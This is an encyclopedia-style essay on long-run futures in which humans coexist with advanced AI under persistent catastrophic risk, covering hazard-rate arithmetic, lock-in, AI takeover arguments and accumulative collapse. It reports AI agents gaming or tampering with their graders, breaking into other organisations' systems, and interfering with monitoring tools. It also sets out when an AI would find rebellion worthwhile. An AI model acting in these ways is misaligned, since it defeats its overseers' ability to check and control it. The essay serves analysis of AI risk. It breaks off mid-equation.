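# Long-run futures with persistent catastrophic risk and no decisive outcome

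## What a future without a decisive outcome is, and how its risk adds up

An unresolved future is a long period in which humanity lives alongside advanced artificial intelligence (AI), no one permanently settles who or what is in charge, and a serious risk of catastrophe persists. The idea belongs to the study of existential risks, which are threats that could permanently end or ruin humanity's prospects. Most people who discuss advanced AI assume that, early on, either people will secure lasting control over AI systems, AI systems will take lasting control themselves, or humanity will die out. Each of these would be a decisive outcome because it would settle who or what shapes the future and be very hard to reverse.

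Under that definition, an outcome is decisive only if it is effectively irreversible. Neither a treaty that holds for forty years nor a government's ten-year monopoly on the best AI systems is decisive, because rivals can still undo them. Extinction is permanent without anyone's effort, but the other decisive outcomes need lock-in, the point at which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. A world could go without lock-in for a very long time, and in quite different ways.

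A future without a decisive outcome could look like a century of AI incidents and recoveries. Every few years a group of AI agents breaks into a payment network or a power grid, or a company loses track of a model for several weeks. Engineers shut the systems down and repair the damage, legislators tighten the rules, and companies deploy the next generation. Similar but smaller events have already happened. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the imagined century the incidents are larger, and although people recover from every one, at the end they still cannot show that they would recover from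 the next.

A society can recover from many disruptions and still be getting weaker. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts sudden catastrophe with an "accumulative" kind, in which a series of lesser disruptions weakens institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. People living through these disruptions would see much the same list of past incidents whether their society was learning from them or being weakened by them. Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" only for the sudden kind, but a collapse after slow erosion would be just as final, so it also counts as a decisive outcome.

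Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff between AI-armed states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this regime, which resembles nuclear mutual assured destruction, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. In one hypothetical future, three powers live this way for two hundred years. Each watches the others and stops short of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), and every decade or so one disables another's data centre. None of them wins, and any act of sabotage could start a war.

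### Its place among Bostrom's four trajectories

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts long-run futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds. In a plateau, technological capability levels off near the present level or somewhat above it. In posthumanity, technological or economic development radically changes the human condition, for example through very long lives or minds that run on computers.

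Bostrom plots these families by level of development over time. In an unresolved future, who is in control remains unsettled and danger continues. This can occur within recurrent collapse, a plateau or posthumanity, and can end in extinction, so an unresolved future overlaps with the four families rather than forming a fifth. The century of incidents looks like a mild recurrent collapse, with setbacks in place of falls. The standoff looks like a plateau, if the sabotage does hold technology down. Either could also continue among people Bostrom would call posthuman, since wealth and long lives do not by themselves settle who is in charge.

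Bostrom doubts that recurrent collapse or a plateau would last, and his reasons partly apply to any future without a decisive outcome. An endless cycle of collapse needs a cause that is always strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill the species, and that is a very delicate balance to maintain forever. A plateau that people choose needs a decision against further development that binds every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. In the cyclical case, each period brings some chance that the cycle ends in posthumanity or extinction. Unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough, the cycle eventually ends with probability one.

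An unresolved future is less fragile than a plateau in one respect, because technology can grow freely and only the question of control has to stay open. The breakout argument still applies, with any decisive outcome counting as a breakout. Bostrom allows that a plateau might last longer if a very stable political system, with much greater powers of surveillance, chose to preserve the status quo. But that system would be, or nearly be, what Bostrom elsewhere calls a singleton, a world with one highest decision-making authority that can prevent threats to its own position. The most durable plateau is therefore itself a decisive outcome, so it doesn't support the view that the future will stay unresolved.

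### Catastrophe, security and the sources of risk

An existential catastrophe, which Bostrom calls an existential disaster, is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples short of extinction: a collapse that leaves people as foragers for ever, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. Bostrom suggests that an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to cause extinction, and he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from. An unresolved future can therefore include enormous disasters.

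Decisive outcomes and existential catastrophes overlap but are not the same. Secure human control is a decisive outcome and may be very good. Lasting AI dominance is also decisive, but it is an existential catastrophe only if humanity loses most of its potential as a result. People can reasonably disagree about whether permanent exposure to risk is already a loss of that kind.

Ord calls the way out "existential security" and describes it in *The Precipice* as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*). He does not aim for zero risk and thinks that trying for it could do harm. He treats risk as a budget for humanity's whole future, which each generation can use up but not refill. An unresolved future by definition lacks existential security, though it may be moving toward it.

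How quickly humanity should try to leave a dangerous situation depends on where the danger comes from. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time spent there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry that traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of asteroids. If nobody deflects them, one of a given size is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, however long that takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest case. State risks are a reason to hurry, but transition risks give no general reason to hurry or delay.

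A transition can leave behind a lasting state risk, as the invention of nuclear weapons did. Advanced AI could do the same, as in the standoff between AI-armed states. The century of incidents is closer to a series of transitions, one for each generation of models, but over a long enough series the risk adds up as it does in a state. If each generation carried a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, humanity would have about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred of them.

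### The arithmetic of survival

The hazard rate, h, is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Let S(t) be the chance of surviving to time t. In each short interval dt, humanity loses a fraction h(t)dt of whatever chance it had left, so dS/dt = −h(t)S(t). Starting from S(0) = 1, the solution is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this formula and call the area under the whole hazard curve, which is the hazard rate added up over time, cumulative risk. It is not a probability and can go well above 1. A cumulative risk of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival, and one of 10 leaves about one chance in 22,000. Some chance of lasting survival remains if the total over all future time is finite, but if the total is infinite, the chance of survival tends to zero, however slowly.

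A constant hazard adds up to an infinite total over unlimited time. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a millennium. At 20% a century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A risk of 20% a century is close to Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years, the estimate behind AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Lowering a constant risk only delays catastrophe. Ord calculates that at 1% a century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has survived so far.

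Humanity can have a good chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe if the risk keeps falling. Ord finds that if the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, that chance would be better than 90%. A much higher starting risk of 20% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.223 for the first century. If that hazard halves each century, the total is 0.223 + 0.112 + 0.056 + … = 0.446, and the chance of survival is exp(−0.446), or 64%. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, interprets such results by converting the whole infinite future into an equivalent time at the starting risk. Here the equivalent is two centuries, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

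But the hazard has to fall fast enough. Suppose that century n carries 1/n of the first century's hazard, so the second century has half and the tenth has a tenth. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the chance of survival tends to zero, though very slowly. From the same 20% start, it is 52% after ten centuries, 19% after a thousand and 4% after a million. Eubanks proves that a slightly faster decline is enough. If the hazard falls as 1/n raised to any power greater than one, the sum is finite and some chance of surviving for ever remains. The table compares several paths, all with a 20% risk in the first century.

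| Hazard in century n, relative to the first | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 11% | 0 |
| 1/n | 52% | 0 |
| 1/n^1.1 | 55% | 9% |
| 1/n² | 71% | 69% |
| Half the previous century's | 64% | 64% |

After a thousand years, the paths where the hazard falls as 1/n and as 1/n^1.1 are only three percentage points apart, and nobody living through either could tell which one they were on. Yet catastrophe is eventually certain on the 1/n path, while on the other it may never happen. No finite record of survival can therefore show that cumulative risk is finite, and anyone who claims that it is needs a reason to expect the hazard to keep falling.

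A single source of constant risk is enough to reduce the chance of surviving for ever to zero. Eubanks illustrates this with data stored on hard drives. If each drive has an even chance of failing in any year, and the owner rebuilds the failed ones and adds one more drive every year, the data have a 29% chance of lasting for ever. If there is also a fixed yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the drives together, that chance falls to zero. In the same way, making most AI incidents rarer would not secure an unresolved future if a single route to catastrophe kept the same yearly probability. Stagnation does not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard rate was perhaps much lower than today. People would then face the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again,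 and with enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

The hazard could also rise. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which a number of actors could each use a civilisation-ending technology. In a case where the median survival time would be 600 years with a constant number of actors, 1% annual growth in their number cuts it to about 190 years.

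If the hazard is high today, a long future therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis being true. This hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude that a long future requires such a fall, and their growth models describe one way it might happen.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the survival formula to infer a limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction from how long humans have already survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were above 1 in 14,000, the odds of lasting that long would be under one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. Ruling out every rate that would make this record less than 10% likely lowers the limit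 to 1 in 87,000, and applying the same test to the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers it to 1 in 870,000. Survivorship bias could affect these limits, since only a species that survived can do the calculation. In the simplest model of that bias, the limits changed by less than a factor of two. A model in which observers can never appear early would undermine them, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible.

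A human-made risk of 0.1% a year would be more than 870 times the natural rate implied by the longest of these records. Humanity's long survival is not evidence that it is safe from dangers earlier humans did not face. Even the natural rate would eventually end humanity, so "for ever" in these calculations means for as long as nature allows. Over a finite period like this, a constant risk can be acceptable if it is small enough. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

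### Stable, or only slow to end

A condition can last a long time without being stable. If it has a constant 0.01% chance of ending each year, it will last 10,000 years on average, longer than recorded history, but it is certain to end eventually. To be stable over the very long run, its yearly chance of ending must shrink fast enough that the sum of those chances over all future years stays finite.

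For an unresolved future, that total must include every way the period can end, including the good ones. Suppose that each year brings a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe and a 0.3% chance that people secure lasting control. The period then lasts 250 years on average and ends in catastrophe one time in four. Such a future is unstable, but it usually ends well. Showing that an unresolved future must end therefore does not show that it must end badly.

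The word "equilibrium" is confusing here because people who disagree about such futures also use it differently. Those who think an unresolved future must end are thinking about probability, because the chances of a breakout add up however calm the period looks. Those who think risk can fall without a final settlement don't require the world to reach a resting point. They have in mind a lasting decline in the hazard, during which the world may change a great deal.

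Writers on humans and AI systems mostly borrow from biology. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) defines mutualism as a relationship that leaves humans better off than they were before AI. It calls mutualism unstable because exchange alone will not sustain it as AI becomes far more capable. The argument depends on leverage, which is what one party can withhold from another, or the harm it can impose, if they fail to agree. Since growing capability causes the instability, mutualism might last for as long as capability stayed the same. In Lo and Zhao's evolutionary model, a behaviour persists if natural selection favours it, meaning that it gives the AI systems that practise it the best compounded growth over the long run. Coexistence requires more, since selection may favour some alignment (the degree to which an AI system's goals include what humans want) but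 not enough to keep the human population from declining.

Deterrence between states, like a bargain between humans and AI systems, requires what game theorists call an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. This definition covers incentives but not accidents. Three powers could each have excellent reasons to maintain their standoff and still face a 0.1% yearly chance that a false alarm starts a war that nobody survives. Their standoff would be an equilibrium, but it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

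## The view that such a future must end

Many people who have thought about an unresolved future believe it could last decades or centuries but will eventually end in a decisive outcome. They disagree about what would bring that outcome. Some expect a sudden end, when AI systems outgrow every means of containing them. Others expect a government, an alliance or a machine to become strong enough to make its position permanent. Still others expect smaller damage to accumulate until civilisation is too weak to survive the next shock. A world that avoided one of these endings could still reach another.

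### Sudden resolution

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people could not coexist for long with AI far more capable than themselves. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They also answer several hopes about what would happen next, including, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, that AI would value humans as trading partners and that it would leave them alone in a very big universe.

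In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates how much energy a superintelligence would give up by sparing humanity. A superintelligence seeking energy might surround the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson shell. Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap for its sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault does not give strangers $77 just because he can afford to, and Yudkowsky likewise does not expect a superintelligence that does not care about people to leave Earth its sunlight.

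People might not be able to keep their sunlight by buying it, because a superintelligence might have the option of taking it. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both do better by trading than by not trading, even if one of them is better at producing everything. But *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that mutual gains are guaranteed only under certain conditions, which fail if one party can force the other to work or seize its resources. Suppose people could turn their sunlight into goods worth 10 units a year to the AI, while the AI could make 1,000 units from the same sunlight. Trade would gain the AI at most 10 units a year, while seizing the sunlight would gain it 1,000, minus whatever the seizure used up.

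Yudkowsky's argument depends on humans posing almost no danger to a superintelligence that seizes Earth's sunlight, and this is its weak point. That sunlight is less than one two-billionth of the energy the superintelligence would have, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the rest would outweigh the gain. He and Soares think humans could not pose even that much danger because the gap in ability is too large. If they are wrong about the gap, the superintelligence would have a reason to leave humans alone, because it would gain so little by taking what they have.

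*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes an AI that would try to seize a person's resources at odds of one in fifty thousand if the universe lasted only a day, and at still worse odds if it lasted longer. A longer future does make rebellion more attractive if the loss from failure stays fixed while the prize grows, but not if a defeated AI also loses its own future. Suppose coexistence brings the AI c a year, a successful takeover brings w a year, and a failed one brings nothing. Over T years, an attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth pwT on average, and coexistence is worth cT, so the AI should rebel only if p is greater than c/w, whatever the value of T. An AI that already has 90% of what it could win needs more than a 90% chance of success. In a long future, the AI also loses little by waiting for better odds, which is a reason to expect it to rebel eventually, but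 not soon.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would get only one attempt at controlling superhuman AI. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains their comparison with space probes. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its builders did not anticipate something it encountered on arrival. Tests on an AI that cannot yet escape are similarly poor evidence of how one that can escape will behave. The argument is serious, but a review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

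Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion from a general claim about security. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security: every security system eventually fails, and if one has not failed yet, "just wait longer." In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compares lasting control over superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a bug on the first attempt, then keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He adds that the victim of an ordinary hack can get a new password and credit card, but humanity could not recover from extinction.

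*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks this argument into premises. The first is that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. The second is that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program, can approach certainty but never reach it. The third is that a system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it stays valid. If these premises are true, nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but it doesn't follow that safety will fail. A fatal failure is certain only if the risks from successive generations of AI add up without limit, and they would not if each generation carried half the risk of the one before.

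Yampolskiy does not expect the risk to shrink like this. He grants in the interview that defenders can keep up "for a while", but he thinks the gap in intelligence will eventually become too wide, and defenders have to protect an unlimited number of weak points while an attacker needs only one. He answers the objection that most bugs are harmless by saying that the damage they do grows with the system's capability. His case therefore depends on capability continuing to rise faster than people's ability to check it. *Designing for perpetual control* adds that a learning machine will eventually change in an unsafe way if only a tiny fraction of its possible changes are safe. This assumes that nothing ever returns the machine to a safe state.

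The mathematical results that Yampolskiy cites are weaker support than they first appear. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, so there can be no universal test for safe AI. But developers can try to build one program that they are able to check, without having to judge every possible program. Yampolskiy quotes this reply from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Under another result, Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs roughly as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways of going wrong. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. It says that the impossibility of control only "approaches a mathematical fact", partly because the formal results are less thorough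 than those in pure mathematics.

Yampolskiy also describes an exception. He argues that as a system becomes more capable, its autonomy grows and human control shrinks, but that people could stop at a point where they give up some capability to keep some control. Such a system could still be very useful and carry only limited risk. If everyone stopped there, an unresolved future might last much longer.

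### Settlement

Someone would have to enforce such a limit on every government and laboratory, and an authority that could do so for centuries would come close to being a singleton. In a 2006 paper, *What Is a Singleton?*, Bostrom proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI, or a shared moral code with effective means of enforcement. Bostrom points to the long growth of political units from bands to city-states to nations, and to communication and surveillance technologies that make large territories easier to govern. The trend is real but far from steady, since many empires have broken up.

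Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a stronger reason for this view. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One example would be a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from easily available materials, because some people would use it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing very harmful things, the world cannot reliably solve serious global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will always be willing to cause destruction.

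If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, humanity must choose between repeated devastation and much stronger policing and global government. Devastation need not mean extinction. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. People could rebuild after such a disaster, but they would rediscover the same technology. A vulnerable world could therefore collapse and recover repeatedly for a long time without a decisive outcome, though each disaster would give people a new reason to create an authority able to prevent the next one.

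Past attempts at permanent rule have ended quickly. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the usual causes of failure. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A regime that governed the whole world would face no threat from foreign powers. Rulers die and their successors want different things, but AI systems need not die. Soldiers and officials can switch sides, but a regime could replace them with AI systems that share its goals.

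Such an institution would need to preserve its founders' intentions, and Finnveden and colleagues think it could do so almost perfectly. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess how it applies to cases its drafters never considered, but a stored AI mind or a detailed computer emulation of a human brain could answer new questions directly. Redundant copies would protect the data. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error at some point, a majority vote has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong with three copies and about a 0.001% chance with five. With copies spread around the world, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

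Even with perfect storage, an AI's goals can drift, because acting in the world requires learning, and learning may change those goals. To limit this, the institution could frequently reset its AI systems to tested versions. For a hard decision, it could run several copies of the original mind, give each the facts in a different order, and compare their answers. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some argument reliably changed the systems' values, the institution could ban it, and in the extreme it could halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about alignment and drift than about storage, and they admit they cannot rule out every source of change.

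The institution would also have to withstand attack. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance and argue that it could then afford to watch everyone. In 2022, eight chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, rented for about $10 an hour. In a world with far more AI systems than people, giving every person a loyal AI observer would take up only a small part of the economy. Asteroids and volcanoes would not destroy a civilisation that had copies of everything it needed and an energy source other than the Sun. The remaining threats are aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, and perhaps some unforeseen physical event. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

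These are claims about what is possible, and a large majority of the world's powers would first have to agree to set up such an institution. But Finnveden and colleagues also give a general reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually, even if nobody plans to. Suppose the yearly chance of entering is 0.5% and the yearly chance of leaving is 0.001%. After 500 years, the society has about a 92% chance of having entered, and in the long run it spends 99.8% of its time there. If leaving were as likely as entering, it would spend only half its time there.

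The settlement could happen gradually. A dominant group might first secure its position for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for a few centuries, and only slowly decide what to preserve. People living through this could believe the future was still open when there was almost no chance left of changing it.

Disunity can also become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues give an example in which many independent groups leave for space in different directions, making global coordination impossible for good. They count this as a lock-in, even though it locks in the absence of a singleton. Every group might still face danger from its neighbours or its own AI systems. The argument from stable states therefore shows that some features of the world will probably become fixed, but who is in control need not be one of them.

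Rivals may also start a war before anyone achieves a settlement. Keep The Future Human lists four ways a race to build AGI can end: an agreement or an outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or they all carry on to superintelligence. A side that came close to winning would look like a mortal threat to nuclear-armed rivals, who would try to steal or destroy its work. It therefore predicts either a catastrophic war or a victory for AI. A footnote allows one exception, in which the racers come to see the race as suicidal, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to see nuclear war near the end of the Cold War.

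Yampolskiy thinks every security system fails, while Finnveden and colleagues think a well-designed one could hold for longer than the Earth will exist. Either view suggests a way for a future with no decisive outcome to end. If people can make control over AI last, some group may use it to lock in its position. If they cannot, AI systems will probably escape, and Finnveden and colleagues expect a failure of alignment to end in rule by misaligned AI. But these are not the only possibilities, because control might last well enough to prevent an escape without any group becoming dominant. And if every security system fails, those of a dictator or a ruling AI will fail too, which would leave extinction as the only decisive outcome sure to last.

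### Build-up

Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative catastrophe that starts with many ordinary AI systems, whose separate disruptions make one another worse. It requires neither a superintelligence nor a winner. In a decisive catastrophe, a single misaligned superintelligence starts the damage, reaches nearly every part of society, and becomes harder to stop as it gains resources. The main difference is that a superintelligence takes away people's ability to correct mistakes, while accumulating damage gradually erodes it.

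Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants, software agents and connected household devices run much of daily life. Civilisation survives, but convincing fakes and propaganda tailored to each person have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals link hacked household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make more dangerous pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships practise mass surveillance, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

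Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets already weakened by manipulation, and the crash sets off protests and riots. After years of propaganda, people distrust one another and their governments, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions become abnormal. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack leads to global breakdown, though a healthier society might have survived it.

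Most of these steps are plausible, but the last one, from breakdown to irreversible collapse, has the least support. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local problem can quickly become a global one, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. Kasirzadeh also says that the hypothesis still needs computer simulations and better ways to detect when society is close to a threshold.

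Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, also argue that civilisation can spend years one accident away from disaster. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough ability, access and authority to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People could create this state by giving AI systems more responsibility to save money or keep up with rivals, or an AI system could create it by getting around its restrictions. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to make this state hard to avoid.

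According to Stix and colleagues, either misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction could then trigger the loss of control. As an example of a pure malfunction, they describe how some older language models, when asked about one very rare string of text, explained the word "distribute", a response nobody had intended or foreseen. A similar fault in a system that ran a power grid or a weapons network could do great harm even if researchers had completely solved alignment. And because a system's abilities, permissions and surroundings keep changing, evidence that it was safe last year may not apply this year. They therefore call every deployment "a roll of the dice" unless the chance of a trigger is zero.

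They still think people might hold off disaster indefinitely, in what they call a perennial state of suspension. This would take several layers of protection, including thorough testing before deployment, limits on what AI systems can do, constant monitoring by humans and AI, and emergency plans. The two claims are compatible only if the chance of disaster at each deployment keeps falling fast enough. If that chance stayed fixed, disaster would eventually happen. If the number of deployments doubled every year, the chance per deployment would have to fall by more than half every year for there to be any chance of avoiding disaster forever.

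Many of the possible catastrophes would not end such a future, either. Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into a "bounded" kind, which does great damage but which people can still contain, and a "strict" kind, which they equate with human extinction. Their argument that society will eventually face a loss of control covers both kinds, and a long series of bounded losses would look much like the century of incidents and recoveries. They also give no probabilities and rely partly on the precautionary principle, so their conclusion is better read as advice about what to prepare for than as a forecast.

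The first incidents in such a series may already have happened. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents went beyond their instructions, entered other organisations' computer systems, or interfered with the tools meant to monitor or grade them. One was the intrusion into Hugging Face that Lo and Zhao describe. None of these incidents came close to ending civilisation, and people contained the damage. The hopeful interpretation is that engineers and lawmakers now know about weaknesses they might otherwise have discovered in a far worse way. Kasirzadeh's account suggests a gloomier interpretation, in which each recovery leaves society slightly more fragile.

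Counting the incidents will not show which interpretation is right, because the count would also rise if companies used many more agents, looked harder for problems or became more honest about them. The 2026 record fits Yampolskiy's prediction, which he repeated in 2020, that AI failures would become steadily more frequent and more serious, but it also fits these other explanations. Whether the same kind of failure returns after a repair, and whether each recovery takes longer than the last, would be more informative. Stix and colleagues say it is an open question which small failures are warnings of larger ones.

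The two possibilities could look alike for years. Suppose three societies each start with a 0.1% yearly chance of existential catastrophe. In an unchanging society, that chance stays constant. In a weakening society, it grows by 0.01 percentage points every year, and in a learning society, it shrinks by 2% every year. After ten years, all three have about a 99% chance of having survived. After a hundred years, the chance is 90% for the unchanging society, about 55% for the weakening one and about 96% for the learning one. The learning society also has about a 95% chance of never suffering a catastrophe from this source, while the other two are certain to suffer one eventually. The record of incidents so far covers only a few years, which is far too short to tell these societies apart.

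Learning from small failures may also not protect people from the failure Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Engineers mostly learn from a fault how to prevent similar ones. If a superhuman AI fails in ways that weaker systems never could, a century of well-handled incidents might make people more confident without making them much safer.

### From "eventually" to "soon"

An unresolved future that must end could still outlast every institution that exists today. With a 0.01% chance of ending each year, it would last 10,000 years on average. Yampolskiy's thesis that every security system eventually fails would be true whether a system lasted a week or a million years. His separate reason for expecting an early end is that AI capability is growing quickly and defenders are falling behind.

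Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is more informative about when the end would come, because it does not require small risks to add up. If they are right, coexistence fails once AI is sufficiently superhuman, so the end comes soon if someone builds such a system soon. Restrictions on building it would postpone the end for as long as the restrictions lasted. The accumulative argument gives no date without an estimate of how quickly societies repair themselves.

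Finnveden and colleagues give the best general reason to expect an early settlement. Social processes and technological progress cause most wars and shifts of power, and AI could speed up both, since its hardware sends signals far faster than human neurons do. People might then live through many such upheavals in a single year. An unresolved future that would have lasted 5,000 years at today's pace would last only a century if AI made history run fifty times faster. People who wanted to live out their lives in safety would also have to make society much more stable than before, and making that stability permanent might then take little extra effort. But factories take time to build and legislatures take time to agree, so the speed-up would probably be greatest in software and finance and smallest where people have to act together.

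The argument from stable states also assumes that the chance of entering one doesn't keep shrinking. Rivals might get better at blocking each other's attempts at dominance, and engineers might get better at preventing escapes, making a decisive outcome less likely each century. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states that are fairly likely today ever become permanently very unlikely, the world will already have stabilised at least minimally. That is probably true, but this stabilisation might consist only of a lasting ban on a few weapons and reliable ways of shutting down dangerous AI systems, leaving open who controls the future.

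## The view that risk can fall without a final settlement

A society could become steadily safer without anyone ever winning lasting control. On this view, governments, companies and researchers keep lowering the hazard rate fast enough that cumulative risk stays finite, and society gradually reaches existential security. This is the time of perils hypothesis with the added claim that the perils end without a singleton. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the most detailed account of how risk might fall this way, in which people buy more safety as they become richer.

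### Growth when nobody manages the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world that has no safety policy. The hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level comes with both dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines and early detection of new diseases. Technology keeps advancing, so the world passes through every level once.

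If the world stops at any level with a positive hazard, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. The world has a chance of surviving for ever only if it moves on and much higher levels are much safer.

Speed matters because it determines how long the world is exposed to each level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this by adding up the hazard over levels of technology instead of years:

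X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

Here X is cumulative risk and Ȧ is the rate at which technology advances. Doubling Ȧ halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the cumulative risk from that level. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology levels where the hazard is 0.2% a year. The chance of catastrophe is 18% if this takes a century and 9.5% if it takes fifty years.

Acceleration can still raise the danger in the short run. A world that learns to engineer pathogens ten years early will have a more dangerous decade than it otherwise would. But it would have learned to engineer them anyway, and it also gets the later protections ten years early. In this model, a general speed-up therefore never lowers the chance of lasting survival. If later levels of technology stay dangerous, that chance is zero at any speed, and faster growth may only bring the catastrophe forward.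 People who care mostly about the next few decades could have good reason to favor slower growth.

Nothing so far suggests that later levels will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if progress has made the world more dangerous up to now, then under their first model there is only a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

### How a richer society buys safety

In their second model they add policy. The hazard rate becomes

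δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

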